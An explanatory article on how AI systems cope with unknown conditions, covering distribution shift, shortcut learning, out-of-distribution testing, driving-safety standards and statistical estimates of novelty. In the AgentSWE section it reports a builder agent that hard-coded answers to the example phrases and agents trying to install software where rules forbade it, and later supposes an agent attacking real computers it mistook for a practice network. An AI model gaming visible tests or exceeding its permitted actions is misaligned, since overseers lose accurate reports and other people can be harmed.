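# Resilience, adaptability and responsibility of AI systems under unknown conditions

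## Why good test results may not carry over to deployment

An artificial intelligence (AI) system faces unknown conditions when it works in circumstances that its designers did not model or cover with training data. For example, a speech recogniser may have to process an accent missing from its training recordings, or a program that analyses medical images may receive pictures from a new make of camera. Researchers study whether the system keeps working in such situations, whether it can recover or adjust if it does not, and who is responsible for the outcome. Much of this research starts from a limit in how developers normally test AI systems.

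Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Developers collect examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit those examples, so developers do not have to write out rules for the task. For a spam filter, each example is an email with the correct label, "spam" or "not spam". The training distribution is the range of cases the examples come from and how often each kind of case occurs. A spam filter's training distribution might be the office mail of one British company, where newsletters are common and messages in Finnish are very rare.

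A model could fit its training examples simply by memorising them, so developers set some examples aside at random before training and test the model on them afterwards. The usual score on this held-out test set is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, a high score is good evidence that the model will do well on further cases from that distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data. The contract no longer holds when those data come from a different distribution.

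### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it meets in use. To say what has changed, write x for the input and y for the correct answer. The joint probability P(x, y) is how often a given input turns up together with a given answer, and it splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

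In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(y given x), stays the same. For example, a speech recogniser trained on audiobooks might be used in a kitchen with a running tap. The recogniser receives different sounds, but the correct transcription of any particular sound hasn't changed.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x given y) stays the same. For example, a clinic sees many flu patients in January and few in July, but flu causes the same cough and fever in both months.

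Concept shift is a change in P(y given x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a word that once marked a negative opinion and then becomes slang for something good. The correct answer for the same sentence is then the opposite of what it was. A developer who monitors only the inputs can miss this change, because they may look exactly as they did before.

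The three kinds of shift can overlap, and real shifts often mix them. Even pure label shift usually changes P(y given x). For example, if flu becomes rarer, a given cough is less likely to be caused by flu.

A change in how common a condition is can matter a lot even when a detector's accuracy stays the same. For example, a detector might have 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm in 90% of the cases that have the condition) and 90% specificity (it stays silent in 90% of the cases that do not). Developers test it on 1,000 cases, half of which have the condition. It is then used in a place where only 1% of cases do.

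| Per 1,000 cases | Condition in 50% | Condition in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the condition | 500 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 8.3% |

Nothing about the detector has changed. There are simply far more healthy cases on which it can make its 10% of mistakes. With p for the frequency of the condition, the share of alarms that are right is

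sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

and this falls towards zero as p does. Accuracy is a poor guide at low p for another reason as well: a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99% in the second setting.

Medical studies report the same pattern. *Deep Learning-Based Algorithm for Automatic Detection of Pulmonary Embolism* evaluates a system that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. If half the patients have a clot, 91.5% of its alarms are correct, but if a tenth do, 54.6% are. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* covers algorithms that search health records for people with rare diseases. Their median specificity was 99.9966%, or about 34 false flags per million people without the disease. Even so, after adjustment for how rare the diseases are, the median share of flagged patients who had the disease was 3.1%.

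These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay constant. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that features of the study or the population can make them vary with how common the disease is. If the assumption holds and the user knows the new frequency, the formula gives the corrected figure. A user who does not know that the frequency has changed will keep trusting the alarms, even though more than nine in ten are false.

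### Shortcuts and underspecification

The detector in that example worked as well as before on each type of case. Often, though, the model itself performs worse, and a common reason is that it has learned a shortcut. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes shortcut learning as reliance on superficial correlations that happen to predict the answer, rather than on the causal signals the developers intended.

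D'Amour and colleagues describe a case, reported by Winkler and co-workers in 2019, in which a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink was excellent evidence of cancer in the training images, but it would be missing in use, because the network is supposed to help the doctor make that judgment. An ordinary held-out test cannot expose the problem, because the held-out images have ink on them too. A network that ignored the ink would probably have scored lower on such a test, so a developer who picks the model with the best score will tend to pick one that relies on the ink.

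Researchers can deliberately train a model to rely on a pattern that doesn't hold outside its training data. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), they filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. A model trained on the resulting 4,038 reviews learned to predict a positive opinion whenever ambiance was mentioned. Testing the model on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern reveals the problem, but assembling such a test requires knowing about the pattern. According to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, such associations lead language models to make confident, consistent errors that standard error detectors miss and that persist in larger models.

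In the ink case, the training data favoured the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues argued in 2020 that models can go wrong even when the data don't favour a wrong solution, because several solutions often fit the data. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data.

Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance details of training such as the model's starting values. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread is the evidence for underspecification, since the drop alone would be ordinary brittleness. A copy's score on the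 standard test did not reliably predict its score on the altered images. The researchers saw a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two copies' confidence matched their actual success rates almost equally well on the four camera types used in training, but the two behaved quite differently on a fifth.

Good test results may not carry over to new data in newer systems either. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech model built on a language model in six training runs that differed only in their random seed. On held-out recordings from the dataset used for training, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different dataset, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The run that did best on the first test did worst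 on Common Voice, so a developer who chose by the usual held-out test would have deployed the worst of the six for Common Voice speakers. A version with a language model four times the size showed the same pattern over three seeds, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points. The study covers only one family of models and only English, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which test a model on inputs designed to check a specific required behaviour. These tests help with changes that someone has anticipated, but much less with unknown unknowns.

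### Out of distribution, for a model trained on much of the web

An input is out of distribution if it would be impossible or very unlikely under the training distribution. When a classifier is trained on a fixed collection of photographs, researchers can at least compare a new image with that collection. Large language models learn from much of the public web and from other, often undisclosed sources, and people ask them to do almost anything, so it is hard to tell which inputs are new to them.

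Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose defining "out of distribution" separately for each stage of training. A language model is typically pretrained on a huge body of text, then fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses, then trained further on, for instance, people's preferences between answers. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, say with a probability below some threshold. It is out of distribution for the model if it is out of distribution for any stage that matters to the task. A programming request in an odd format may be familiar from pretraining but unlike the fine-tuning data. If the model then fails, it does so because it didn't follow the instruction, not because it lacks knowledge, so the remedy is different.

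The definition makes the question more precise, but it is still hard to answer because someone must choose the thresholds, and outsiders can seldom estimate the probabilities without seeing the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can therefore look robust because a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the user's goals or the form of the interaction change. One way around this is to study small models trained on data with known contents. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers took stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no spelling mistakes, and introduced typing errors into a chosen share of the words. These errors are new to a model trained only on the clean stories. This makes the experiment well controlled, but typing errors in simple stories are very different from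 the situations that worry users of large models.

### A current measurement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. A benchmark from October 2026 measures one version of this gap for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task through many actions, using tools or moving in an environment.

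*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build other agents. In the ten tasks that started from scratch, the builder received a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and two example cases. It could submit up to ten versions and see how each scored on the examples. The researchers then allowed no further changes and ran the resulting agent on six unseen cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. A language model graded the output from 0 to 100 against a rubric.

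Five builders attempted the ten tasks in 50 runs, and the average score on unseen cases was 11.2. In eleven of the runs, the builder had reached 90 or more on the supplied examples by the end of development, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

Overfitting, or fitting agents too closely to the examples, does not explain the whole difference, because many of the delivered agents did not run properly. Across the tasks built from scratch, 270 executions on unseen cases left a trace. Of these, 157 (58.1%) failed a basic validity check and scored zero, nearly all because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. Some of these failures were unrelated to the examples, such as attempts to install software in a folder where the rules forbade it. The percentage covers both strong and weak runs, so one cannot subtract it from the gap in the eleven.

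The two causes, execution failure and overfitting, also overlap. One builder, using the model Qwen3.6, wrote a database analysis agent that recognised requests by phrases copied from the two examples and answered with queries written in advance for them. The agent scored 96 at the end of development. On the unseen cases it crashed six times out of six, five of them within a hundredth of a second, because the requests matched none of its phrases. These crashes were logged as execution failures, although overfitting caused them.

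Five other tasks, in which builders had to improve an agent that already worked, give better evidence of overfitting alone because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Even here, part of the difference is luck, since the procedure kept whichever version had scored best on a few dozen cases or fewer.

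The exact figures call for some caution because each agent in the main comparison was built once, and repeated builds can score very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the builders, scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on three attempts at one task. More working time did not close the gap between the examples and unseen cases. In a separate round with two and a half times as long per case, another builder averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on unseen cases.

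Because a score on familiar cases is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones, researchers also look for other properties. Robustness means maintaining performance under changed conditions without changing the system. Resilience means keeping essential functions going through a disruption and recovering afterwards. Adaptability is the system's ability to change its own behaviour or its model of the world to regain or improve performance in new conditions. Responsibility covers the system's own conduct, such as staying within its authority and stopping or asking when unsure, and also the duty of identifiable people or organisations to explain its actions, correct them and remedy any harm.

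## What makes conditions unknown, and whether one can test for them

Designers can keep a condition from being unknown by covering it in the training data or by including it in the system's model of the world, for instance as a variable the system can estimate. If a delivery robot has a variable for rain and a way of driving on wet pavements, rain is a known condition for the robot, even though its designers can't know whether it will rain on a particular day. A pavement covered in firefighting foam would probably be an unknown condition.

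### Known and unknown unknowns

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) calls uncertain things like the rain "known unknowns" because the system can reason about them explicitly. It can assign a probability to each possible value, revise the probabilities as evidence comes in, and choose an action that does reasonably well whichever value is true. "Unknown unknowns" are aspects of the world that the system's models leave out. The robot can't assign a probability to foam because it has no variable for it.

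Designers cannot get rid of the problem by modelling everything, and Dietterich gives two reasons. One is that nobody can list everything an action depends on, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. A car engine starts if there is fuel, the battery has charge and the parts work, but only if nobody has stuffed a potato into the tail pipe. (The matching difficulty with an action's consequences is the ramification problem.) The other reason is the amount of data a complete model would need. Very roughly,

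error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data

so a model ten times as complex needs about ten times as much data to keep the same error rate.

A condition can also be unknown to an AI system even when its designers know about it. Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a vision system to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups, and it did well on a separate test set. Real samples from a stream also contain leaves, twigs and other animals. The classifier had to assign every image to one of its 54 groups, so it would have labelled every twig as an insect. The researchers realised this when they considered using the system on real samples. Twigs were still an unknown condition for the classifier after that, because nobody had put them into the model or the training data.

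A condition that the designers never thought of is unanticipated as well as unknown. The evaluator, who sets the tests, may still have thought of it. Whether anyone can test for an unknown condition depends a good deal on which of them doesn't know about it.

### Open-world AI and the kinds of novelty

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a field of research on unknown conditions, which deals with "sudden and unannounced changes in the environment that degrade an agent's performance". Performance degrades because the agent is operating in conditions that its designers did not anticipate or that its training data do not cover. The agent must detect, characterise and accommodate the novelty by itself, with little time and experience.

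This definition is narrower than "unknown conditions" in that it leaves out harmless novelties and slow drift, which gives developers time to retrain a system. It also leaves out the usual practice with self-driving cars, where a company collects data from its fleet, retrains the software and sends out an update. The definition is wider in another way because it contains the word "or", so a condition can count if the designers foresaw it but did not train for it, or if they did not foresee it but it happens to be in the data.

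Much of the work came from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. Its researchers sorted novelties into eight types and illustrated each with a change to chess.

| Category | Type | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
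| Single entities | Agents | Things with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Multiple entities | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own |
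| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements that do not depend on particular entities | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Complex phenomena | Events | Series of changes that agents do not each bring about deliberately | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

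The hierarchy sorts novelties by which part of the world changes, not by difficulty. A change of one of these types is not necessarily an unknown condition. Any chess programmer, for example, expects opponents to play unfamiliar openings. The hierarchy is more useful as a prompt for test designers, who can use it to think of changes in rules and relationships as well as strange objects.

### The operational domain

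Designers can reduce the number of surprises by stating the conditions in which a system is meant to work. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines this operational domain as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". A note adds that "designed" here means "specified". The conditions can include place, time and weather, as well as the vehicle's speed or the range of its sensors. For example, a domain might be motorways in dry weather and daylight at up to 60 km/h. Only a fully self-driving car, Level 5 on the industry's scale of automation, has an unlimited domain.

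A stated domain still contains unknown conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes stated domains as approximations of the real conditions. "Dry daylight", for example, includes moments when a low sun reflects off the back of a polished tanker. Cars will also leave their domain unintentionally, such as when fog comes down halfway along a motorway. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls such exits inevitable in an open environment.

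The domain does provide a reference point for claims about safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the idea from cars to AI in general. It argues that without a stated domain, general-purpose models have too many possible applications for evaluators to assess their risks manageably. An evaluator can draw up tests for a model that summarises hospital discharge letters in English, but a model that people may use for anything presents much the same difficulty as a Level 5 car.

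### Three hard cases

A rare event inside the stated domain is the easiest of these cases to misclassify. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the operational domain as a region within the world, and the model as an imperfect copy of that region. Its example is a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside it, but the model may not have learned that sign. Because the designers covered the rare sign, it is not an unknown condition, and more images of it may solve the problem. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification. If that sign is also missing from the training data, it is an unknown condition, even though the car may meet it on a road where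 the car is supposed to work.

Whether an event is rare is therefore a separate question from whether anyone anticipated it. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) makes this distinction for mobile phone networks. Engineers have methods for events that are extremely rare but anticipated, and those methods don't help with events that nobody anticipated.

A second hard case is a familiar object in a new role, such as the swapped rooks and bishops. A program that checked each piece separately would detect nothing unusual, because each is an ordinary piece on an ordinary square. Only the arrangement is new, so whether the position is novel to the program depends on what its designers assumed about arrangements. The swapped position is one of the 960 legal starting positions of Chess960, a published chess variant, so designers who built their program to play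 that variant have already modelled it.

The hardest case is a real setting that the system mistakes for a simulation. Suppose an agent is told to break into a practice network, but a set-up mistake connects it to other people's computers, as happened in several security tests in 2026. Everything it sees may look as it would in the exercise. A check for out-of-distribution inputs could find nothing, because the inputs are familiar and only the consequences of the agent's actions have changed. In Matthiesen and colleagues' mathematical model, a system can make far fewer distinct observations than there are states of the world, so an ordinary state and a disastrous one can look alike.

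This case qualifies as novelty if novelty is a change that breaks an assumption built into the system, since the agent acts on the assumption that it can do no outside harm. The case fits less well with Holder and colleagues' requirement that performance must get worse, because the agent may complete its task and get a full score while somebody else is harmed. It meets that requirement only if the measure of performance includes the harm.

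### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Older car safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a failed component or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers cars that work as built but are still dangerous, because the specification is incomplete or the technology is inadequate. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The standard calls the circumstance that sets off such behaviour a triggering condition.

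The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they make the system behave hazardously. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that "known" refers to what people know in advance about what will occur in operation, not to what the model has learned. The aims below follow that paper and the summary by Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*. The examples are invented.

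| Area | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | Changing lanes in light traffic | Maintain or enlarge the area |
| Known, hazardous | Low sun blinds the camera | Evaluate the risk and change the function until it is acceptable |
| Unknown, hazardous | A pattern on a lorry, which nobody has yet noticed, makes the car brake | Bring the probability down to an acceptable level through testing |
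| Unknown, not hazardous | The car correctly passes a load of a kind nobody thought of | Maintain or enlarge the area |

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One hazardous scenario that occurs every day can be worse than a thousand that each occur once a century. When testers discover a hazardous scenario, it becomes known and developers can deal with it directly. The risk from scenarios that remain unknown is harder to assess. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Recommended methods include exploring real roads and running a fleet of test vehicles for a long time. Developers must also plan to monitor the cars after release, because they may need to reassess the risk if, for example,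 traffic rules change.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues examined ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022) in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). They found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although other definitions depend on it. They propose a non-circular definition, behaviour that can lead to a potential source of harm, and work through an example in which plates of ice slide off the roof of a lorry. To calculate the risk, a developer needs the probability of meeting the triggering condition, here a lorry with ice on it, and can estimate that only if someone has thought of the condition. The standard has been due for revision since October 2025, but better definitions would not remove this limit.

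### The argument that nobody can test for unknown conditions

Matthiesen and colleagues argue convincingly that designers cannot prepare for unanticipated events with the usual methods. They write about mobile networks, which must keep working through disasters nobody planned for, but their reasoning applies to other AI systems. It has four premises when restated as an argument about testing.

1. To test a system under some condition, a tester must either create the condition or come across it.
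2. No tester can create a condition that nobody has anticipated. Lists of threats and sets of synthetic data contain only what their makers thought of.
3. The unanticipated conditions that matter are too rare for testers to come across by chance.
4. Good performance under the tested conditions does not guarantee good performance under different ones.

If all four hold, no test can show that a system will cope with conditions that nobody has anticipated.

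Matthiesen and colleagues also show mathematically that training gives little weight to rare events, even when a developer knows all the probabilities. Most machine learning minimises a system's average loss, a number that measures how bad its errors are. If an event has probability ε, and the loss when it happens is at most L, the event contributes at most ε × L to the average. For an event with a probability of one in a billion and a loss 10,000 times that of an ordinary error, the contribution is a hundred-thousandth of the loss from an ordinary error, so preparing for the event would barely reduce the average loss. An average test score would likewise hardly change if the system failed completely in that event. Developers can give rare events extra weight, but only if they know which events to weight.

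The third premise is the weakest. Matthiesen and colleagues reason that designers could have anticipated any event that is not rare, but designers often overlook common conditions, and ordinary testing finds many of these because they are common. For example, the database agent in the AgentSWE benchmark crashed on all six unseen requests, none of which was a one-in-a-billion event. The argument is strongest for events that are both rare and unanticipated, but there are three replies to it even in those cases.

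### Hiding novelties from the designers

A useful test needs only a condition that the agent's designers have not anticipated, even though the second premise concerns conditions that nobody has anticipated. Holder and colleagues report that in earlier research the people who designed an agent had often evaluated it too, so the "novelties" did not surprise them. The SAIL-ON programme therefore put a firewall between ten teams that designed agents and six that evaluated them. The evaluators wrote programs to generate novelties, introduced them partway through a trial and measured whether the agents recovered. The agents also had to work in several settings, including Monopoly and Minecraft, which makes it harder to build an agent around guesses about one game.

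Holder and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes results difficult for peer reviewers to verify. The separation was also incomplete. In the final phase, agents had to describe each novelty in terms of the eight-type hierarchy, using a language that both sides had agreed on, so the designers knew the categories even if they didn't know the specific cases.

A bigger limitation is that evaluators still have to imagine the hidden novelties themselves. Holder and colleagues concede that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered". Coping with fifty hidden changes to Monopoly is good evidence that an agent will cope with a fifty-first from the same evaluators. That evidence extends to real-world changes only to the degree that they resemble the evaluators' changes, and nobody can measure that resemblance in advance.

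### Estimating how often something new will happen

A tester can also put a number on surprises without naming any of them. The simplest way is to run the system many times and count failures, whatever their cause. Suppose there are none in 3,000 runs. The true failure rate, p, need not be zero, but a high rate would make such a clean record unlikely. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

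p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 runs the upper bound is about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.1%, a series of 3,000 clean runs would turn up only about one time in twenty. The bound is still a modest assurance, since at a million operations a day it allows for up to 1,000 failures daily. To bring it down to one failure in a million, a developer needs three million clean runs.

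Developers of driver assistance systems use this kind of calculation. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) take an example from the annexes to ISO 21448, in which an emergency brake must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers cause one such collision every B kilometres on average, the rule of three requires about 3B kilometres of driving without a false alarm. If B were two million, an invented figure, that would be six million kilometres. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 4.7B. Betschinske and colleagues note that the same method requires unfeasible distances for higher levels of automation. They reviewed ways to reduce the effort and found none that could fully replace field testing.

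Another method estimates how often new kinds of situation will occur, whether or not the system fails in them. It goes back to the Second World War, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good were working on the German Enigma cipher. According to *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), Turing wanted to check only some of the possible words while keeping the chance of meeting a new one low. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen is

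number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose that a developer has logged 10,000 operations and sorted them by type of condition, and that 40 types occurred just once. The estimate is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. At a million operations a day, about 4,000 would fall outside the types on the developer's list. (These are 4,000 operations and not 4,000 different types, since some of the new types will recur.)

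The formula rests on the assumption that the observations came in random order. Each of the 10,000 was then equally likely to come last, so there is a 40 in 10,000 chance that the last one belonged to a type that occurs only once, and was therefore new when it arrived. The chance that the next observation is new should be very similar. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes that the method assumes no particular form for the underlying distribution, but that its estimates vary a lot in small samples.

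The 0.4% figure is an estimate, not an upper limit. *The Voice of Optimization* gives an upper bound that holds for any distribution at a chosen confidence level, and for this example the bound is about 9.6% at 95% confidence. The true figure is probably far lower, because the bound allows for the worst case.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Nothing new will ever appear if the developer records only "day" and "night", whereas everything is new, and the estimate is close to 100%, if every distinct camera image is its own type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with 1,533 short recordings from movement sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity, such as walking, gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of recordings fell into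 types with fewer examples than the minimum the researchers had set.

When Pal and colleagues divided a second set of sensor data still more finely, about 95% of the recordings belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the match as evidence that the problem is general. This evidence is weak, because they chose how finely to divide each set of data, and small samples with many categories usually give high figures. The researchers also calculated these shares directly from the samples, so types with no examples did not count toward them.

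Good–Turing's dependence on types limits what it can reveal about unknown unknowns. The estimate covers only new combinations of things that somebody decided to record. If the log has no column for what is on the road surface, it will record the day with the firefighting foam as an ordinary wet day. Even with the right columns, the estimate gives only the total probability of all unseen types. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results of this sort do not give the probability of any particular unseen event.

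Nor does a new type necessarily mean a failure. Pal and colleagues relate the two with a simple identity. Here B is the share of operations in unfamiliar conditions:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in familiar conditions + B × accuracy in unfamiliar conditions

If B is 0.4% and a system is 99% accurate in familiar conditions, it would score 98.6% overall even if it failed in all unfamiliar ones. Few people would suspect a problem from that score, yet the system would be failing about 4,000 times a day in unfamiliar conditions.

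### Why a changing world breaks both estimates

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that conditions in future operation will come from the same one. Independence fails easily. If a car encounters hail only once but its camera records the storm in 50 consecutive frames, hail appears in the log 50 times and isn't counted as a type seen once. The log then contains too few types seen once, so the Good–Turing estimate is too low.

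Good–Turing estimates err in that direction on real text. *Forking* (2026) used the method to predict how often a word in unseen text would be a new continuation of the words before it. The estimates were 0.86 to 0.94 times the measured rates. *Forking* found a similar shortfall when comparing two halves of the training text, so differences between the training and unseen text were not the only cause. An error of 6–14% is tolerable for many purposes. If the estimate of 4,000 new conditions a day were too low by the same proportion, the real number would be about 4,300 to 4,700.

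A change in the distribution can cause much larger errors. Suppose the 3,000 clean runs all took place in summer, and in winter 2% of runs meet ice, on which the system always fails. The failure rate is then 2%, twenty times the upper bound, which was calculated correctly but only for summer. Similarly, suppose a city suddenly allows electric scooters onto its roads, and the next day they appear in 5% of operations. Then 50,000 operations include something new, when the estimate was 4,000. A software update causes the same problem by changing the system instead of its surroundings, since the clean runs tested the previous version.

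Opponents can deliberately violate the assumption. Holder and colleagues mention attacks on strong Go programs that use a cyclic pattern of play. An attacker who has found such a weakness will use it in every game, even if the pattern was rare before. Both estimates are therefore most useful for ordinary surprises in a fairly stable setting. Many unknown unknowns are changes to the setting itself, and a long clean record is poor evidence about those.

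### Relying on stated assumptions

The remaining reply is based on what stays the same when conditions change. Dietterich points out that causal models carry over to new situations better than correlational models do, as long as the causal variables are the same. This answers the fourth premise, because results from tested conditions can extend to untested ones if the same causes operate in both.

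Braking distance is a simple example. On a level road, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

v² ÷ (2μg)

to stop, where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second on dry asphalt, with μ at about 0.7, the distance is 29 metres. On ice, with μ at about 0.1, it is 204 metres. A program that had only learned to predict stopping distances from speed on dry roads would answer 29 metres for ice as well. A program with the formula and a measurement of the friction can get the right answer on a surface that nobody has ever tested.

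The developer has replaced an endless list of road surfaces with a few assumptions: the road is level, the friction measurement is correct, and the brakes can use all the available grip. People can check these one at a time, and the car can monitor some of them while driving. A stated operational domain works in much the same way. But if a developer uses another learned model to detect departures from the domain, that model needs its own domain, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* points out.

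Matthiesen and colleagues want designers to go further by making as few assumptions as possible, keeping them very general, and making sure that the system still functions when they fail. A tester can help by deliberately breaking the assumptions, such as by driving the car on a hill or giving it a false friction reading. The tester doesn't need to guess which event will cause the failure, but somebody must have noticed the assumption. The assumption that the road is level is easy to spot once the formula is on paper, but few people who start a car are aware of assuming that there is no potato in the tail pipe.

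## Reliability and robustness: performing steadily when conditions vary

A colleague can get most things right and still be unreliable. In AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, researchers at Princeton University write that people also expect a reliable colleague to get the same job right consistently, cope with imperfect conditions, admit uncertainty, and make mistakes that are usually fixable. For AI systems, reliability similarly covers how consistently and predictably a system performs and how badly it fails. Robustness is one part of reliability, and means maintaining performance when conditions change, without changing the system.

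Engineers defined reliability long before machine learning, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies their definition to AI. Anyone who calls a system reliable should be able to say what it is meant to do, for how long and in what conditions it must work, and what evidence shows that it does. A lift maker, for example, can say what counts as a failure, what loads the lift must carry and which tests it passed. An average benchmark score doesn't support such a claim, because it doesn't give the probability that the system will work correctly, and without unacceptable side effects, every time somebody uses it. A system can also fail when none of its parts seems to have failed. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. Its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows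 it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can yet fully apply the engineering definition of reliability to AI agents. It is unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. Agents also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. The paper therefore measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four aspects of behaviour that recur in safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes.

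### Robustness without noticing anything

A system can be robust to a change without detecting it. Suppose a program answers questions about flights from a database that lists the departure time first, and an update then puts the airline first. A program that looks for the field named "departure" gives the same answers as before, even though it can't detect the new order and hasn't been modified itself. A program that reads whichever field comes first will now give the airline's name as the departure time.

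The first program is robust only to some changes. It will fail if the next update renames the field "dep_time", so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies which changes it covers. A system can also be unaffected by a change for a bad reason. A spam filter that lets everything through will be just as accurate as before when senders start misspelling words.

Robustness is harder to separate from resilience in agents. An agent that retries a search after the tool times out has detected the fault and responded to it. Rabanser and colleagues still count this as robustness, because they compare only how many tasks the agent completes with and without faults. How well the agent recovers is part of resilience and has to be measured separately.

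### Three ways to score robustness

The simplest score is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio, capped at 1. It shows what share of a system's successes remains after the change, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how well the system copes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy under changed conditions | 48% | 80% |
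| Ratio | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Errors per 100 cases, before and after | 50 → 52 | 10 → 20 |

Under the changed conditions, B still gets 80 cases in 100 right, even though its errors have doubled, and A gets 48. A has the better ratio, so a user who chose by the ratio would choose the worse system.

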